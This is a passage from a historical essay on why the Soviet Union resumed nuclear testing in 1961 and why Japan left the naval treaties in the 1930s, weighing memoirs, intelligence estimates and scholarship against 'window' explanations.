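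According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev told the scientists that he had already decided to resume testing, and only Sakharov openly objected. Sakharov argued that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security. In an autobiographical essay published by The New York Review of Books in 1974, he quotes the note he passed to Khrushchev. He warned in it that resuming tests would undermine the talks and start a new round of the arms race, especially in intercontinental missiles and missile defence.

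Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner, where he answered it in a speech. He said Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave foreign policy to the specialists. Soviet policy had to rest on strength, he argued, even though nobody could say so aloud. He claimed Soviet policy had helped to elect Kennedy in 1960, but saw little use in a president who was "tied hand and foot". Sakharov thought the speech reflected more than Khrushchev's personal opinion. The scientists understood that the tests were meant to support the new policy on Germany.

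Sakharov had lost a similar argument in 1958, when he tried to stop the tests that preceded the moratorium. A page of his memoirs, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023), describes his proposal that September. Designers would rework the devices due for testing so that the military could deploy them untested. The weapons programme would drop its rule that every device must be tested before entering service, and would rely more on computers and on experiments short of a full explosion. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, broadly agreed and flew to Yalta to persuade Khrushchev. Khrushchev rejected the plan and, Sakharov heard, never trusted Kurchatov again.

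That refusal mattered in 1961 because a weapons programme that requires a test of every design will accumulate untested ones during a moratorium, and the pressure to resume will grow even if rivals do nothing. Sakharov's plan would have eased this pressure, with some loss of confidence that the weapons worked.

The most famous bomb of the series seems to have been an afterthought. Wellerstein writes that Khrushchev apparently asked the scientists on 10 July what they would like to test, and was delighted when one of them suggested a bomb of 100 megatons (the energy of 100 million tons of TNT). The idea was older than the meeting, since some of the designers later recalled discussing such a weapon after reading foreign press reports in 1960. But the Presidium had decided to test before Khrushchev took up the idea, so the bomb cannot have been the original reason for resuming.

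### From McCloy's visit to the first test

On 26 July, three weeks after his talk with Chen Yi, Khrushchev discussed testing with McCloy. He said that scientists were pressing him to resume because many discoveries and inventions had accumulated, and that Western threats over Berlin had increased the pressure. He said he had resisted so far, and that whether to test was "a question of the future". He added that the scientists had offered him a 100-megaton bomb, which they said needed test explosions, and that he had told them the Americans might help them by testing first.

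Some of what Khrushchev told McCloy may have been true, but he was concealing a decision that he had described to Chen Yi as settled. A government that intended to test would have wanted McCloy to leave with the impression he was given. One could argue that the Presidium had approved only preparations and that Khrushchev still felt free to cancel the tests, since he told the Indian prime minister in September that a disarmament treaty would make them unnecessary. However, that reading is hard to square with his telling Chen Yi that the tests would go ahead.

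In the early hours of 13 August, East German forces began to close the border around West Berlin and put up the barriers that became the Berlin Wall. The Wall stopped the flight of skilled workers and intellectuals, which Khrushchev had described to Chen Yi as a serious problem. It did not give him the peace treaty or remove Western troops from the city, so he still had reason to put pressure on the West, and preparations for the tests continued.

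At the end of August, Dean presented another set of compromise proposals at the 337th session of the Geneva talks. Tsarapkin, who had just spent a weekend in Moscow, showed no interest. The broadcast followed on the evening of 30 August Washington time, when it was already 31 August in Moscow. The American government had already learned of the announcement through intelligence channels and begun to draft a reply, according to the US Department of State. Time reported that the first explosion came 49 hours after the Soviet announcement.

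In its official statement, the Soviet government argued that NATO was arming and had threatened war over the German treaty, and that the Soviet Union could not risk another surprise like Hitler's attack in 1941. It claimed that the United States was about to test underground and needed only a pretext. It also objected that France had kept testing despite Soviet warnings and that French weapons served the whole alliance, and it asked how the West would react if Czechoslovakia tested bombs while everyone else refrained. Finally, it argued that a test ban would not end the arms race, because the existing nuclear powers could keep stockpiling weapons they had already proved.

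The argument about France was weak by then because, as Stelle pointed out, France had not tested since 15 May, when the Soviet government threatened to resume testing if France continued.

Khrushchev was more candid in person. Time reported that he told two visiting left-wing British politicians he had resumed testing to shock the West into negotiating over Germany and disarmament. On 6 September Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, told him in Moscow that the decision to test was a blow to world opinion, and that Khrushchev himself had done much to persuade people that testing was over. Khrushchev replied that the West had answered his proposal for a German treaty with threats of war, leaving him to choose between capitulating and showing his strength. The notes of that meeting are in the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961).

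### The American estimate of 7 September

American intelligence agencies produced a joint explanation within a week of the first test. Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-11-61, classified secret, assessed why the Soviet Union had resumed testing and what it would do next. The text is in the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). A second copy, the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), lists the agencies behind the estimate, including the intelligence branches of the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission. No agency dissented, although the FBI abstained because the subject was outside its jurisdiction.

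The analysts began with technical motives, which they thought had grown stronger as the pause went on. Soviet designers would want to test warheads for use against incoming missiles, very large bombs, small light ones, and designs that used less fissile material or gave more yield for their weight. Missile defence was probably the most urgent. The analysts admitted they did not yet know enough about the new tests to say what they were for. Khrushchev gave their guess some support the day before they finished, when he told Nehru that the first three tests had been of small anti-missile and anti-aircraft weapons, though this was also the most defensive description he could have given.

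The estimate described military pressure as a major and growing factor, but the only evidence it cited was Khrushchev's own statements, so it is not an independent source on this point. If he exaggerated the pressure to McCloy and others, the analysts may have repeated the exaggeration.

The analysts were more confident about Berlin, which "almost certainly played a major role" in the timing. Khrushchev had hoped that threats would win concessions, but the West stood firm and made military preparations. According to the estimate, he then tried a display of new aircraft, a halt to troop reductions and a supplementary defence budget. When these failed to move the West, he turned to nuclear tests as a more forceful display. The analysts dated the decision to late July, and noted that preparations for possible tests had been under way at the test sites for many months.

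The Soviet record contradicts this sequence. When Khrushchev told Chen Yi on 5 July that the Presidium had decided to test, he had not yet announced the halt to troop reductions or the extra spending, which he expected to do in a speech on 8 July. The tests were therefore part of a campaign of pressure from early on, not a step he took after milder measures had failed. The decision also cannot have been a response to the military measures Kennedy announced on 25 July. Khrushchev told McCloy the next day that he did not yet know what Kennedy had said. When he complained to Chen Yi about Western threats of mobilization, he was reading about them in the press.

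The wrong date also affects the estimate's account of how Soviet leaders weighed the blame for testing first. The analysts thought that in the spring these leaders had expected the United States to test first and take the criticism, leaving them free to follow. In their view, Moscow had to decide whether to go first only by July or August, when no American test was in sight. But the Presidium had decided by 5 July, when it was still reasonable to expect an American test. Officials in Washington had been discussing one in June, although the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman thought it would be extremely difficult to prepare before August, according to ICAAD. If Soviet leaders did hope to let the Americans go first, they gave up that hope sooner than the analysts realized, and presumably had some reason not to wait.

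The estimate is more convincing on the exact date of the announcement. Leaders of the non-aligned states were about to meet in Belgrade and were likely to condemn any return to testing. Announcing the tests two days before the meeting was better than defying a new resolution. The shock might also lead the delegates to call for negotiations over Berlin, as they did. The United Nations General Assembly was due to take up the test ban soon afterwards and would probably have welcomed the new Western proposals. The longer Moscow waited, the more political damage it would suffer by breaking the moratorium.

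The analysts also judged it very unlikely that new designs could become operational weapons in time to affect Soviet military strength over the next few months. Proof tests of weapons already in the stockpile might be an exception, since they could give commanders more confidence in those weapons. Khrushchev wanted his German treaty by December, so new warheads could help him get it only by frightening people.

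### How far to trust the memoirs

Much of what historians know about the scientists' side comes from accounts written years later. These accounts are uneven and conflict on who started the process.

Sakharov's account is the most reliable. He told the story in 1974, while still living in the Soviet Union under official attack, and again in his memoirs, and the main points stayed the same. English versions differ on the minor question of whether Khrushchev said he would be a "slob" or a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The Soviet notes of the talk with Chen Yi confirm that Khrushchev had already decided, and that he linked the tests to Germany. Sakharov seems to have added one detail in hindsight, since he identifies the new German policy with the Berlin Wall, which East Germany did not build until five weeks after the meeting.

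Khrushchev's memoirs, which date from after his colleagues removed him from power in 1964, largely defend his record. Wellerstein notes that Khrushchev claimed in them that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume testing. He did not invent this claim in retirement, since he had told McCloy much the same in 1961. But he told McCloy this while hiding a decision, and the claim was convenient for him, so repeating it does not make it more reliable.

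Anatoly Veselovsky, who worked on the bombs at Arzamas-16, gives a third account in *Tsar-Bomb Is 50* (2011). He writes that Soviet intelligence had learned that the United States was developing new weapons and was ready to test them in 1961. He places the final decision in July, when the laboratory's leaders told Khrushchev that they could build a 100-megaton bomb. This makes the scientists' offer the turning point, but the Presidium had already decided before the Kremlin meeting. Veselovsky is also careless about dates, implying that Marshal Biryuzov, who died in an air crash in 1964, was already dead when the big bomb exploded in October 1961. His account is more useful on the work he saw himself than on what the leadership knew or thought.

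He reports that the physicists at Arzamas-16 had already divided up the new charges among themselves before the government ordered the tests, and that they then rushed to meet a starting date of 1 September. They did not have enough computers and had to borrow those of the Academy of Sciences' mathematical institute at night and at weekends. His account supports the American finding of long preparation, but it also suggests that much of the programme was unfinished when Khrushchev made his decision. Khrushchev had said in 1958 that a test series took a year to prepare. The Soviet Union started one within about two months of the decision, which would have been difficult without much earlier work.

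### Five explanations

Wellerstein writes that Khrushchev judged Kennedy weak and wanted to look tough to him. Records of Khrushchev's conversations partly support this. He described Kennedy to Chen Yi as neither warlike nor experienced, and to Nehru as young and clever but afraid of looking like a coward. But he mostly meant that Kennedy was weak at home. He thought the president could not stand up to the Pentagon, Congress and the press, and might therefore make a dangerous decision.

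This is an awkward reason for testing, because frightening Americans would make it harder for such a president to compromise. Khrushchev admitted to Nehru on 6 September that the tests had worsened Kennedy's position, since anyone who now argued for a settlement would be accused of giving in to intimidation. He wanted the neutral states to supply the public pressure that would let Kennedy make concessions. A low opinion of Kennedy may have made Khrushchev bolder over Berlin, but none of the records shows that he chose to test because he expected Kennedy not to respond.

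The Soviet Union had tested intercontinental missiles but deployed hardly any, and the United States had many times more nuclear weapons, some of them at bases around the Soviet border. Wellerstein argues that this weakness left Khrushchev desperate to appear strong. This explanation fits both Khrushchev's interest in a lighter bomb that would fly further and his boast about giant bombs, which could suggest power that the missile force did not yet have.

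Khrushchev denied any such weakness. In the second of his talks with Nehru, recorded in Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he compared Soviet delivery systems to a car and American ones to a horse cart. He would have said this whether he was bluffing or believed it, so the boast doesn't show which was true. The missile explanation rests mainly on what later historians know about the balance of forces. That balance gave Khrushchev a motive, but the records do not show him acting on it in July.

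The evidence is enough to establish that the Soviets had a backlog of untested designs. Khrushchev told McCloy about the accumulated inventions, the American analysts assumed they existed, Veselovsky remembered physicists already working on new charges, and an old rule required every device to be tested. The backlog's value is harder to judge. Sakharov, who knew the designs, thought more tests would bring little technical benefit, but he was also arguing against them on other grounds.

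Soviet leaders also felt that they were behind in testing. Khrushchev complained to Nehru that the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many explosions as Britain, America and France combined, and that the West ought to accept parity. A backlog and a sense of being behind help explain why the moratorium grew less attractive every year, but they would also have been reasons to test in 1960 or 1962.

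Most of the evidence that soldiers and scientists pressed Khrushchev to resume testing comes from Khrushchev himself, as does most of the evidence in the American estimate. Sakharov's 1974 essay gives some independent support, describing a powerful group of military and industrial managers who cared only about their work. But at the one meeting for which detailed accounts survive, Khrushchev was giving instructions, and the only person who challenged him wanted fewer tests. He had also told Chen Yi that he was waiting for the scientists to say when they would be ready. The scientists and generals probably wanted to test, and their wishes made the decision easier, but there is little sign that they forced it on him.

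Intimidation over Berlin is the best-supported explanation. Khrushchev gave it as his reason to Chen Yi before the tests, and Sakharov heard it at the Kremlin. Khrushchev repeated it to the British visitors and to Nehru after the tests began, and American analysts reached a similar conclusion without access to Soviet records. The government publicly presented the tests as defence against Western threats over Germany, but Khrushchev privately told Chen Yi that the Soviet Union had caused the German crisis itself, in its own interests, because the West would never leave Berlin unprompted. He put the risk of war at about five per cent and thought it worth taking.

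The explanations are partly compatible. The backlog gave the weapons laboratories something to test, and Soviet weakness in missiles may have made a show of strength more attractive. Only the Berlin crisis explains why Khrushchev would break the moratorium in the summer of 1961, two weeks after promising to wait for the Americans. It does not fully explain the choice of weapons, since intimidation did not require small anti-missile warheads. But once he had decided to accept the political damage of testing, the laboratories had every reason to test whatever they had.

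Chinese pressure is a weaker explanation for the decision. The American analysts believed that Beijing had pressed Moscow not to sign a test ban, but when McCloy asked Khrushchev whether this had changed his position at Geneva, Khrushchev denied it. Chen Yi welcomed the decision to test as well timed, but he heard about it only after the Presidium had made it.

### Was 1961 a window case?

The first check is whether leaders saw an advantage, and Khrushchev clearly did. He expected the tests to put pressure on the West and to improve his bombs. He also thought the timing was good. Chen Yi heard him say that the economy, domestic politics and relations with other socialist countries all favoured an offensive abroad.

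The evidence that Khrushchev expected the advantage to pass is much weaker. On 7 September, Nehru asked him whether the United States or anyone else might overtake the Soviet Union militarily. A leader who was testing because he expected to lose his lead might have said yes, if only to justify himself. Khrushchev answered that it was hard to know how strong the other side was, but that he believed the Soviet Union was ahead. He added that it should be stronger than its rivals, which is an argument for racing at any time. He never gave a date in these conversations by which an American gain would make testing less useful.

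Khrushchev believed that delay would weaken his position in Germany. He told Nehru that West Germany was growing more powerful every year and already had a leading part in setting NATO's policy. This resembles a declining state's fear, but it was a reason to want the peace treaty soon, and the tests were a means of getting it. He had set the December deadline himself and could move it. The approaching Belgrade and United Nations meetings did create a short-lived advantage in announcing the tests early, but only after he had decided to hold them.

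The Soviet Union had clearly prepared to resume testing. Physicists already had new charges, crews had worked at the test sites for months, and the first explosion came less than nine weeks after the talk with Chen Yi. The American analysts called the site preparations contingent, as one would expect of a government that had promised to test if its rival did. These preparations prove that the Soviet Union was ready to use an opportunity, but not that it had planned all along to create one. The analysts also considered whether it had tested secretly during the pause but offered no evidence that it had, and Khrushchev assured McCloy that his conscience was clear.

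The timing fits the Berlin crisis far better than any forecast about American weapons. Khrushchev chose to test while he was building up pressure for the German peace treaty, and the date then depended largely on when the devices were ready. If he had been timing his decision by the American programme, it would have made sense to wait a little longer, because an American test would have released him from his pledge and spared him the blame. He knew this, since he told McCloy that the Americans might help him in this way. Veselovsky's claim about intelligence on American plans suggests a different motive, fear that the United States would abandon the moratorium first. But no other private account makes this claim, and Khrushchev told McCloy that he did not know whether the United States would test.

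The Soviet decision therefore meets the first and third checks, but not the second or fourth if the strategic window has to be in the arms race. Khrushchev did see a different strategic window in the Berlin crisis, which he had largely created. The crisis made a display of nuclear strength more useful to him that summer than it would have been in a quiet year.

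## The record of Japan's decision to leave the naval treaties

Khrushchev could announce his decision to his scientists and ignore the one who objected, but no Japanese leader in 1934 had that kind of power over the navy. The decision to leave the naval treaties took more than four years. The admirals who wanted to leave had to defeat a rival group of admirals before they could win over the cabinet. The navy and the ministers who gave way to it may have acted for quite different reasons.

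### Ten percentage points

The quarrel went back to the Washington Conference, where Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister, accepted a naval ratio of 60 per cent. Kanji Kato, an unrelated vice-admiral who advised the delegation, wanted at least 70. The higher figure came from a rule of thumb described in *Japan’s Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025). Japanese strategists assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defending one. With a Japanese ratio of 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and an attack should fail. At 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was enough for an attack.

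American admirals reasoned in much the same way. In 1927 Rear Admiral Hilary Jones told Japanese negotiators that even 50 per cent would practically assure Japan of parity in its own waters, and that 70 per cent was out of the question. Neither navy could have the margin it wanted without denying the other the same. Jones added that if Japan refused 60 per cent for the smaller classes of warship, the United States would impose that ratio through an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth".

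This exchange appears in *From Washington to London* (Asada, 1994), a study based on Japanese naval records. Historians call the two groups of admirals the treaty faction and the fleet faction. The treaty faction was strongest in the Navy Ministry, which handled budgets and dealt with the cabinet. The fleet faction was based in the Naval General Staff, which wrote the war plans. Asada attributes the split partly to the admirals' careers, since the ministry's leaders in 1930 were experienced administrators, while Kanji Kato and his allies had mostly served at sea or on the staff. An earlier article, *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993), describes how opposition to the limits grew inside the navy throughout the 1920s, when arms control seemed to outsiders to be going well.

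In 1928 the treaty faction was still the stronger one. A committee under Vice-Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura advised the navy minister in confidence that the Washington treaty was "on the whole advantageous" to Japan. The United States and Britain had far more industry, so Japan benefited from holding them to a fixed ratio of capital ships. A dissenting opinion attached to the report predicted that rivalry over the Chinese market would lead to war with the United States. Both sides agreed, however, that Japan needed a 70 per cent ratio in the classes the treaty had left unlimited.

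Nomura's committee saw the treaty mainly as a restraint on the Americans. Anyone who wanted to leave it for strategic reasons had to explain how Japan would cope without that restraint.

### The London compromise

Before the London conference of 1930, the Japanese cabinet approved three demands: 70 per cent of the American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Kanji Kato, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, called the 70 per cent ratio a matter of life or death. He pointed out that Japan already had 74 per cent of the American strength in the three classes combined, and more than 80 per cent in heavy cruisers.

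His staff worried particularly about heavy cruisers. A late 1929 study by its operations division argued that the ships' long range would link American outposts that had been isolated, from Hawaii to Guam and the Philippines. Japan was losing the protection of distance, and the Pacific had been "seemingly reduced to an American lake".

The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador in London, Tsuneo Matsudaira, reached a compromise on 13 March. Japan got almost the overall ratio it wanted, but a third less submarine tonnage than it had asked for. Its ratio in heavy cruisers would be only 60 per cent once the delayed American ships were finished. Reijiro Wakatsuki, the civilian head of the delegation, thought this met the substance of Japan's demands, but his naval advisers thought it met only the least important one. Isoroku Yamamoto, the admiral who later planned the attack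 on Pearl Harbor, threatened to hit a finance ministry official who brought up the cost of the alternative.

Kanji Kato raised the military objections with the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi. He argued that a shortage of submarines would hamper the capture of the Philippines and the plan to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. He also argued that with too few heavy cruisers, the navy could not make up for its inferiority in battleships. Hamaguchi worried more that the conference would break down, and he also wanted to cut spending. On 27 March the emperor told him to work for a speedy conclusion, and the government then ordered the delegates to accept. Oh writes that a cheering crowd met the returning negotiators at Tokyo station in June.

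The navy began to undo the result almost at once. On 23 July 1930 the Supreme Military Council, a body of senior officers that advised the emperor, formally told him that the navy opposed continuing the London treaty after it expired in 1936. The emperor had guessed this was coming and tried to get an assurance that the navy's policy would not bind Japan at the next conference. Vice-Admiral Nobumasa Suetsugu, one of Kanji Kato's closest allies, wrote to Kato that they would have to "force our way to the abrogation of the fatal treaty".

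The council replied in July 1930, and that date is as important as the date of Khrushchev's talk with Chen Yi. The Japanese army had not yet invaded Manchuria, the Depression was only beginning to be felt in Japan, and Franklin Roosevelt was not yet president. These developments therefore cannot explain why the navy first wanted to be free of the London limits, though they may explain why it got its way.

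### Murders and dismissals

A gunman shot Hamaguchi in November 1930, and he died the following year. Early in 1932 members of a secret ultranationalist society murdered Junnosuke Inoue, a former finance minister closely identified with austerity. On 15 May young naval officers and army cadets killed the prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai. The officers received light sentences, and much of the public regarded them as heroes.

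The killings changed the balance inside the navy as well as outside it. Sankichi Takahashi, vice-chief of the Naval General Staff and a confidant of Kanji Kato, argued that the navy had to placate its angry young officers. Drawing on Asada's research, Oh writes that this gave him leverage to expand the staff's authority and reduce the Navy Ministry's.

Mineo Osumi, who became navy minister in 1933, had long opposed concessions. As vice-minister in 1927, he had ordered the delegates at Geneva to withdraw a compromise of 65 per cent for surface ships, and had rebuked the admiral who proposed it almost as if he were a traitor. In 1933 and 1934 he dismissed or prematurely retired the senior officers most committed to naval limitation, including Katsunoshin Yamanashi, Seizo Sakonji and Teikichi Hori, who had all worked on the London negotiations. After that, another minister who doubted the navy's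 advice would have had trouble finding an active admiral to argue against it.

The navy also tried to shape public opinion. According to *Return to great power competition* (2022), a study of the navy's public relations, the Navy Ministry's press office began publishing large numbers of booklets and pamphlets in mid-1933. In September Osumi told an American news agency that Japan would demand a change in the ratios at the next conference. Wakatsuki was still willing to disagree openly. In October, according to the Evening Post's *Attitude of Japan* (1933), he warned that a failed conference would start an arms race with the United States that would be disastrous for Japan.

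By the following summer some civilians were going further than Osumi had. On 20 July 1934 the Imperial Bar Association's *Statement on Washington Naval Treaty* (1934) urged the government to end the treaty. It is hard to say how much of this civilian support for leaving was spontaneous, because it followed a year of navy pamphlets.

### The common upper limit

By the time preliminary talks opened in London in October 1934, Japan had stopped asking for 70 per cent. It now wanted a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for Japan, Britain and the United States. On 24 October Matsudaira, who had negotiated the compromise of 1930, said Japan would not promise to build less than the maximum, because the Japanese people would see that as the old ratio in disguise. This ruled out the most obvious compromise, giving Japan formal equality in return for a pledge to build less.

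By then the cabinet, under Prime Minister Keisuke Okada, had accepted the navy's position. Okada was an admiral who had used his influence in 1930 to get the London treaty accepted. His predecessor was Makoto Saito (not the Saito who was ambassador in Washington). Saito had led the Geneva delegation in 1927 and had told its hardliners that a country with Japan's limited resources should not attempt a sudden expansion of its navy. Neither man had a record of wanting to leave the treaties, so long-standing agreement with Kanji Kato does not explain the cabinet's assent.

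Foreign Ministry spokesman Eiji Amau also declared that "no Japanese government could last one day" if it compromised on ending the treaty, as quoted in Time's *Words of Warning*. Amau had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, because a government that seems unable to compromise is harder to pressure. But two of the four prime ministers before Okada had been shot, so his claim was not absurd.

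With the notice of 29 December, Ambassador Saito delivered a note stating that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Two months earlier, the Naval General Staff had ordered designs for the most heavily armed battleship in the world.

The powers met again in London in December 1935. The British and Americans refused the common upper limit, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936. The existing treaties were already due to lapse, and the walkout ended any real prospect of replacing them with an agreement that included Japan.

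### A ratio that was about to fall

The case that Japan's strategic opportunity was closing begins with heavy cruisers. According to Roger Dingman's U.S. Naval Institute history, Japan's ratio to the United States in these ships was due to peak at 72.2 per cent in 1935. The treaty's timetable for the last three American heavy cruisers, of 10,000 tons each, shows how fast the ratio would then fall.

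| American heavy cruisers | Earliest year | Japan's share of American tonnage | American strength as a multiple of Japan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1935 | 72% | 1.38 |
| 16 | 1936 | 68% | 1.48 |
| 17 | 1937 | 64% | 1.57 |
| 18 | 1938 | 60% | 1.66 |

Under the Japanese navy's rule, an attacker needed 1.5 times the defender's strength. The American cruiser force would pass 1.5 times Japan's in 1937, just after the treaties expired. This comparison is only a rough guide because the rule applied to whole fleets. It is also a reconstruction, and Kanji Kato is not known to have made the calculation. But he and his staff cared more about heavy cruisers than about almost any other class.

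The American building programme also gave Japan reason to expect its actual strength to fall towards the ratio it had signed. Japan's real position in 1930 was much better than its nominal one because the United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed it. Soon after taking office in 1933, Roosevelt ordered nearly $250 million to be spent on new warships. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 then authorized the navy to build up to the treaty limits. According to Dingman, Congress approved more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft, to be built over eight years.

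This shift in relative power was real, and Japanese officers had grounds to fear it, but it is a weak explanation for leaving the treaties. The treaties had not caused the American programme, and only they stopped it from going further. Once they lapsed, the United States could build as many heavy cruisers as Congress would pay for, and Jones had already told the Japanese what that would mean. A navy that expected its best ratio in 1935 had reason to bargain hard that year, or even to fight, but much less reason to choose an exit that would free both sides at the end of 1936, when new Japanese ships would still take years to build.

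The order of events also counts against it. Six months before the Vinson-Trammell Act, Osumi announced that Japan would demand new ratios, and the Supreme Military Council had declared its opposition to the London treaty more than three years before the act. Roosevelt's 1933 programme may have influenced Osumi, but it cannot have influenced the council. The act still probably made the exit easier to defend in Tokyo. While the Americans were not building, supporters of the treaties could say that Japan was doing well under them, but that argument was much weaker after March 1934.

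### Battleships too big for the Panama Canal

Since Japan could not outbuild the United States, its planners looked for an advantage in the size of individual ships. American battleships had to fit through the locks of the Panama Canal to move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific, which limited them to a beam of about 33 metres and a length of about 300 metres. Japanese battleships had no such limit, so they could carry guns that outranged any that an American ship of that size was likely to mount.

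To apply this idea, the navy's designers made five studies of the largest battleship that could use the canal, according to Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis*, an enthusiast's history that draws on the surviving papers of the designer Yuzuru Hiraga. All five had 16-inch guns, so the Japanese chose 18-inch guns for their own ships. American officials also took the canal limit seriously. *Strong Cruisers*, a 1938 newspaper report, says they saw little strategic value to the US Navy in ships above 38,000 to 40,000 tons. They also believed that Japan wanted its giant battleships largely for show.

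The navy had begun planning battleships that exceeded the treaty limit before Japan gave notice. Engineers began work on 18-inch and 20-inch guns in April 1934. In July the constructor Iwakichi Ezaki sketched two battleships, one of 50,000 tons and one of 67,000, when the treaty limit was 35,000. In October the Naval General Staff issued formal requirements for a ship with at least eight 18-inch guns, a speed of 30 knots, and armour that could resist shells from guns as powerful as its own. The first official design followed in March 1935.

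Hiraga had sketched a 62,000-ton battleship with nine guns of almost 18 inches as early as September 1929, before the London conference met. Like the Soviet weapons laboratories, the Japanese design bureau had plans ready for when the limits ended. The sketch is not evidence of a decision to leave, because designers draw many ships that nobody intends to build. The staff requirements of October 1934 are much better evidence, because they came while Japanese diplomats were in London discussing limits, and a ship that met them would have violated every naval limitation agreement Japan had signed.

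It is harder to establish how long the planners expected their lead to last. Warship Projects attributes a building plan for 1936 to 1950 to Kikuo Fujimoto, the head of the design department. Fujimoto expected the Americans to answer with 18-inch guns by 1941, so he wanted the first Japanese ships to have gun mountings wide enough for 20-inch guns. The navy would install these guns between 1941 and 1946 while it built four still larger ships. Under the plan, by 1951 Japan would have eleven battleships with 20-inch guns and would have led the world in gun size for ten years.

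The ten-year figure was the ambition of one designer, Fujimoto, and does not prove that the Naval General Staff expected the same. By the site's own account, details of Fujimoto's own design are vague. Its evidence for the rearmament scheme is that the navy planned some of his cruisers in a similar way, with 6-inch guns that could later be replaced by 8-inch ones. Fujimoto lost his post after one of his torpedo boats capsized in March 1934, and he died in January 1935, the day after he was reinstated. Hiraga's associates then took over the battleship.

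Fujimoto's plan assumed that the canal would hold the Americans back only temporarily. He gave them about five years to respond and planned to be ready with something bigger. The navy's secrecy suggests that its planners also thought the Americans could respond, since there would otherwise have been little point in it. The navy forbade anyone to write down the true calibre, and called the gun a special type of 16-inch weapon. The planners wanted to delay the American response by concealing what the Americans had to match. The government helped by issuing denials. In May 1936 a spokesman said that no 55,000-ton battleship was planned and that the shipyards could not build one, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Japanese Navy* (1936).

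The clearest statement of the strategy is the navy minister's secret testimony to the Diet, the Japanese parliament. The American naval attaché in Tokyo reported it in 1936, and NavWeaps reproduces his version. Without a treaty, the minister said, Japan could build ships suited to its own needs and gain "an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality". The wording has passed through several hands, and NavWeaps gives the minister's name as "Nagano Osumi", which combines the names of Osumi and his successor, Osami Nagano. The testimony probably dates from after the decision, so it might be a later justification, but it agrees with the design work of 1934.

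The navy had told the public and the other powers that it could not accept fewer ships than the Americans, but in secret its minister was telling the Diet that Japan did not need equal numbers. If he meant what he said, the demand for a common upper limit may have had another use. The United States was almost certain to refuse it, and the refusal would leave Japan free to build the ships it wanted. The demand was not merely a pretext, since Kanji Kato had believed in equality since 1921, but officers who cared only about big ships also had good reason to support it.

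### Why the cabinet agreed

None of this explains why ministers accepted the navy's case. Hamaguchi had heard a version of it in 1930 and rejected it.

In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (2017), the political scientist Lionel Fatton blames the structure of the Japanese state. He argues that the navy behaved rationally as an institution. Its job was to oppose arms control that endangered national security, and he thinks that by the mid-1930s arms control did. The government's job was to weigh this against diplomacy. In his account, it failed to do so because civil-military relations had been defective since the early Meiji era, in the late nineteenth century. According to a summary of his argument in Meiji University's *Workshop with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017), the government overreacted.

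In his book, Fatton argues that military officers tend to distrust other countries, plan for the worst case and seek as much power as they can get. In his account, these habits gradually spread to the civilians, until the ministers sincerely believed the navy's claims that the United States was inherently hostile and that Japan had to prepare for war.

But the same defective structure existed in 1922 and 1930, when the government overruled the hardliners, so something else must have changed by 1934. Fatton can answer that the navy's influence grew gradually, and that Osumi's dismissals would have helped by removing the officers who disagreed. That answer, however, makes the purge and the violence essential to the explanation, and neither dates from the Meiji era.

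Oh offers a better account of the timing. He argues that for most of the 1920s Japanese leaders accepted a smaller navy in exchange for standing among the leading Western powers. The bargain also had practical benefits, because Japan depended on foreign loans and wanted to balance its budget. Armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930. A minority in the navy always considered a lower ratio humiliating, but the leadership stayed united until the Depression. The crisis of 1930 and 1931 discredited austerity, parliamentary government and cooperation with the West together, and the consensus was gone by 1932.

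His strongest evidence is that Japan continued to accept naval limits after earlier affronts. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, the Western powers blocked a Japanese proposal on racial equality, and in 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants altogether. Japan still negotiated at Geneva and signed at London, which suggests that resentment alone was not enough to make it abandon the limits. When Matsudaira told an American delegate in November 1934 that the immigration law was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio, Roosevelt dismissed this as a "smoke screen". Roosevelt was too quick to assume bad faith, but he was right that a ten-year-old grievance could not by itself account for a new policy.

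Some of the navy's talk of honour was also calculated. In February 1930 Kanji Kato wrote to Admiral Kiyokazu Abo, the senior naval adviser in London, that the issue was no longer naval power but national prestige. He seems to have felt the insult himself, but in the same letter he asked for more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression", which would stir up the public and stiffen the government.

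Oh and Fatton disagree about the ministers' motives. Fatton argues that they had come to share the navy's fears. Oh argues that the old policy had lost public support and its defenders had lost the means to resist, and he quotes Asada's judgement that the memory of 15 May 1932 "immobilized" the civilian leaders. The careers of Okada and Makoto Saito favour Oh's view, since two moderate admirals seem more likely to have given in than to have changed their minds. Amau's remark about a government falling within a day also points to pressure. But this evidence is circumstantial, and frightened people can also persuade themselves that the policy forced on them is right.

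Changes in economic thinking made it easier to give in. Dingman writes that governments cut spending on warships in the 1920s to restore prosperity, and that by the mid-1930s they were borrowing to spend on warships for the same reason. Japan's economy responded quickly. Hamaguchi had wanted the London treaty partly because it saved money, but his successors valued those savings less.

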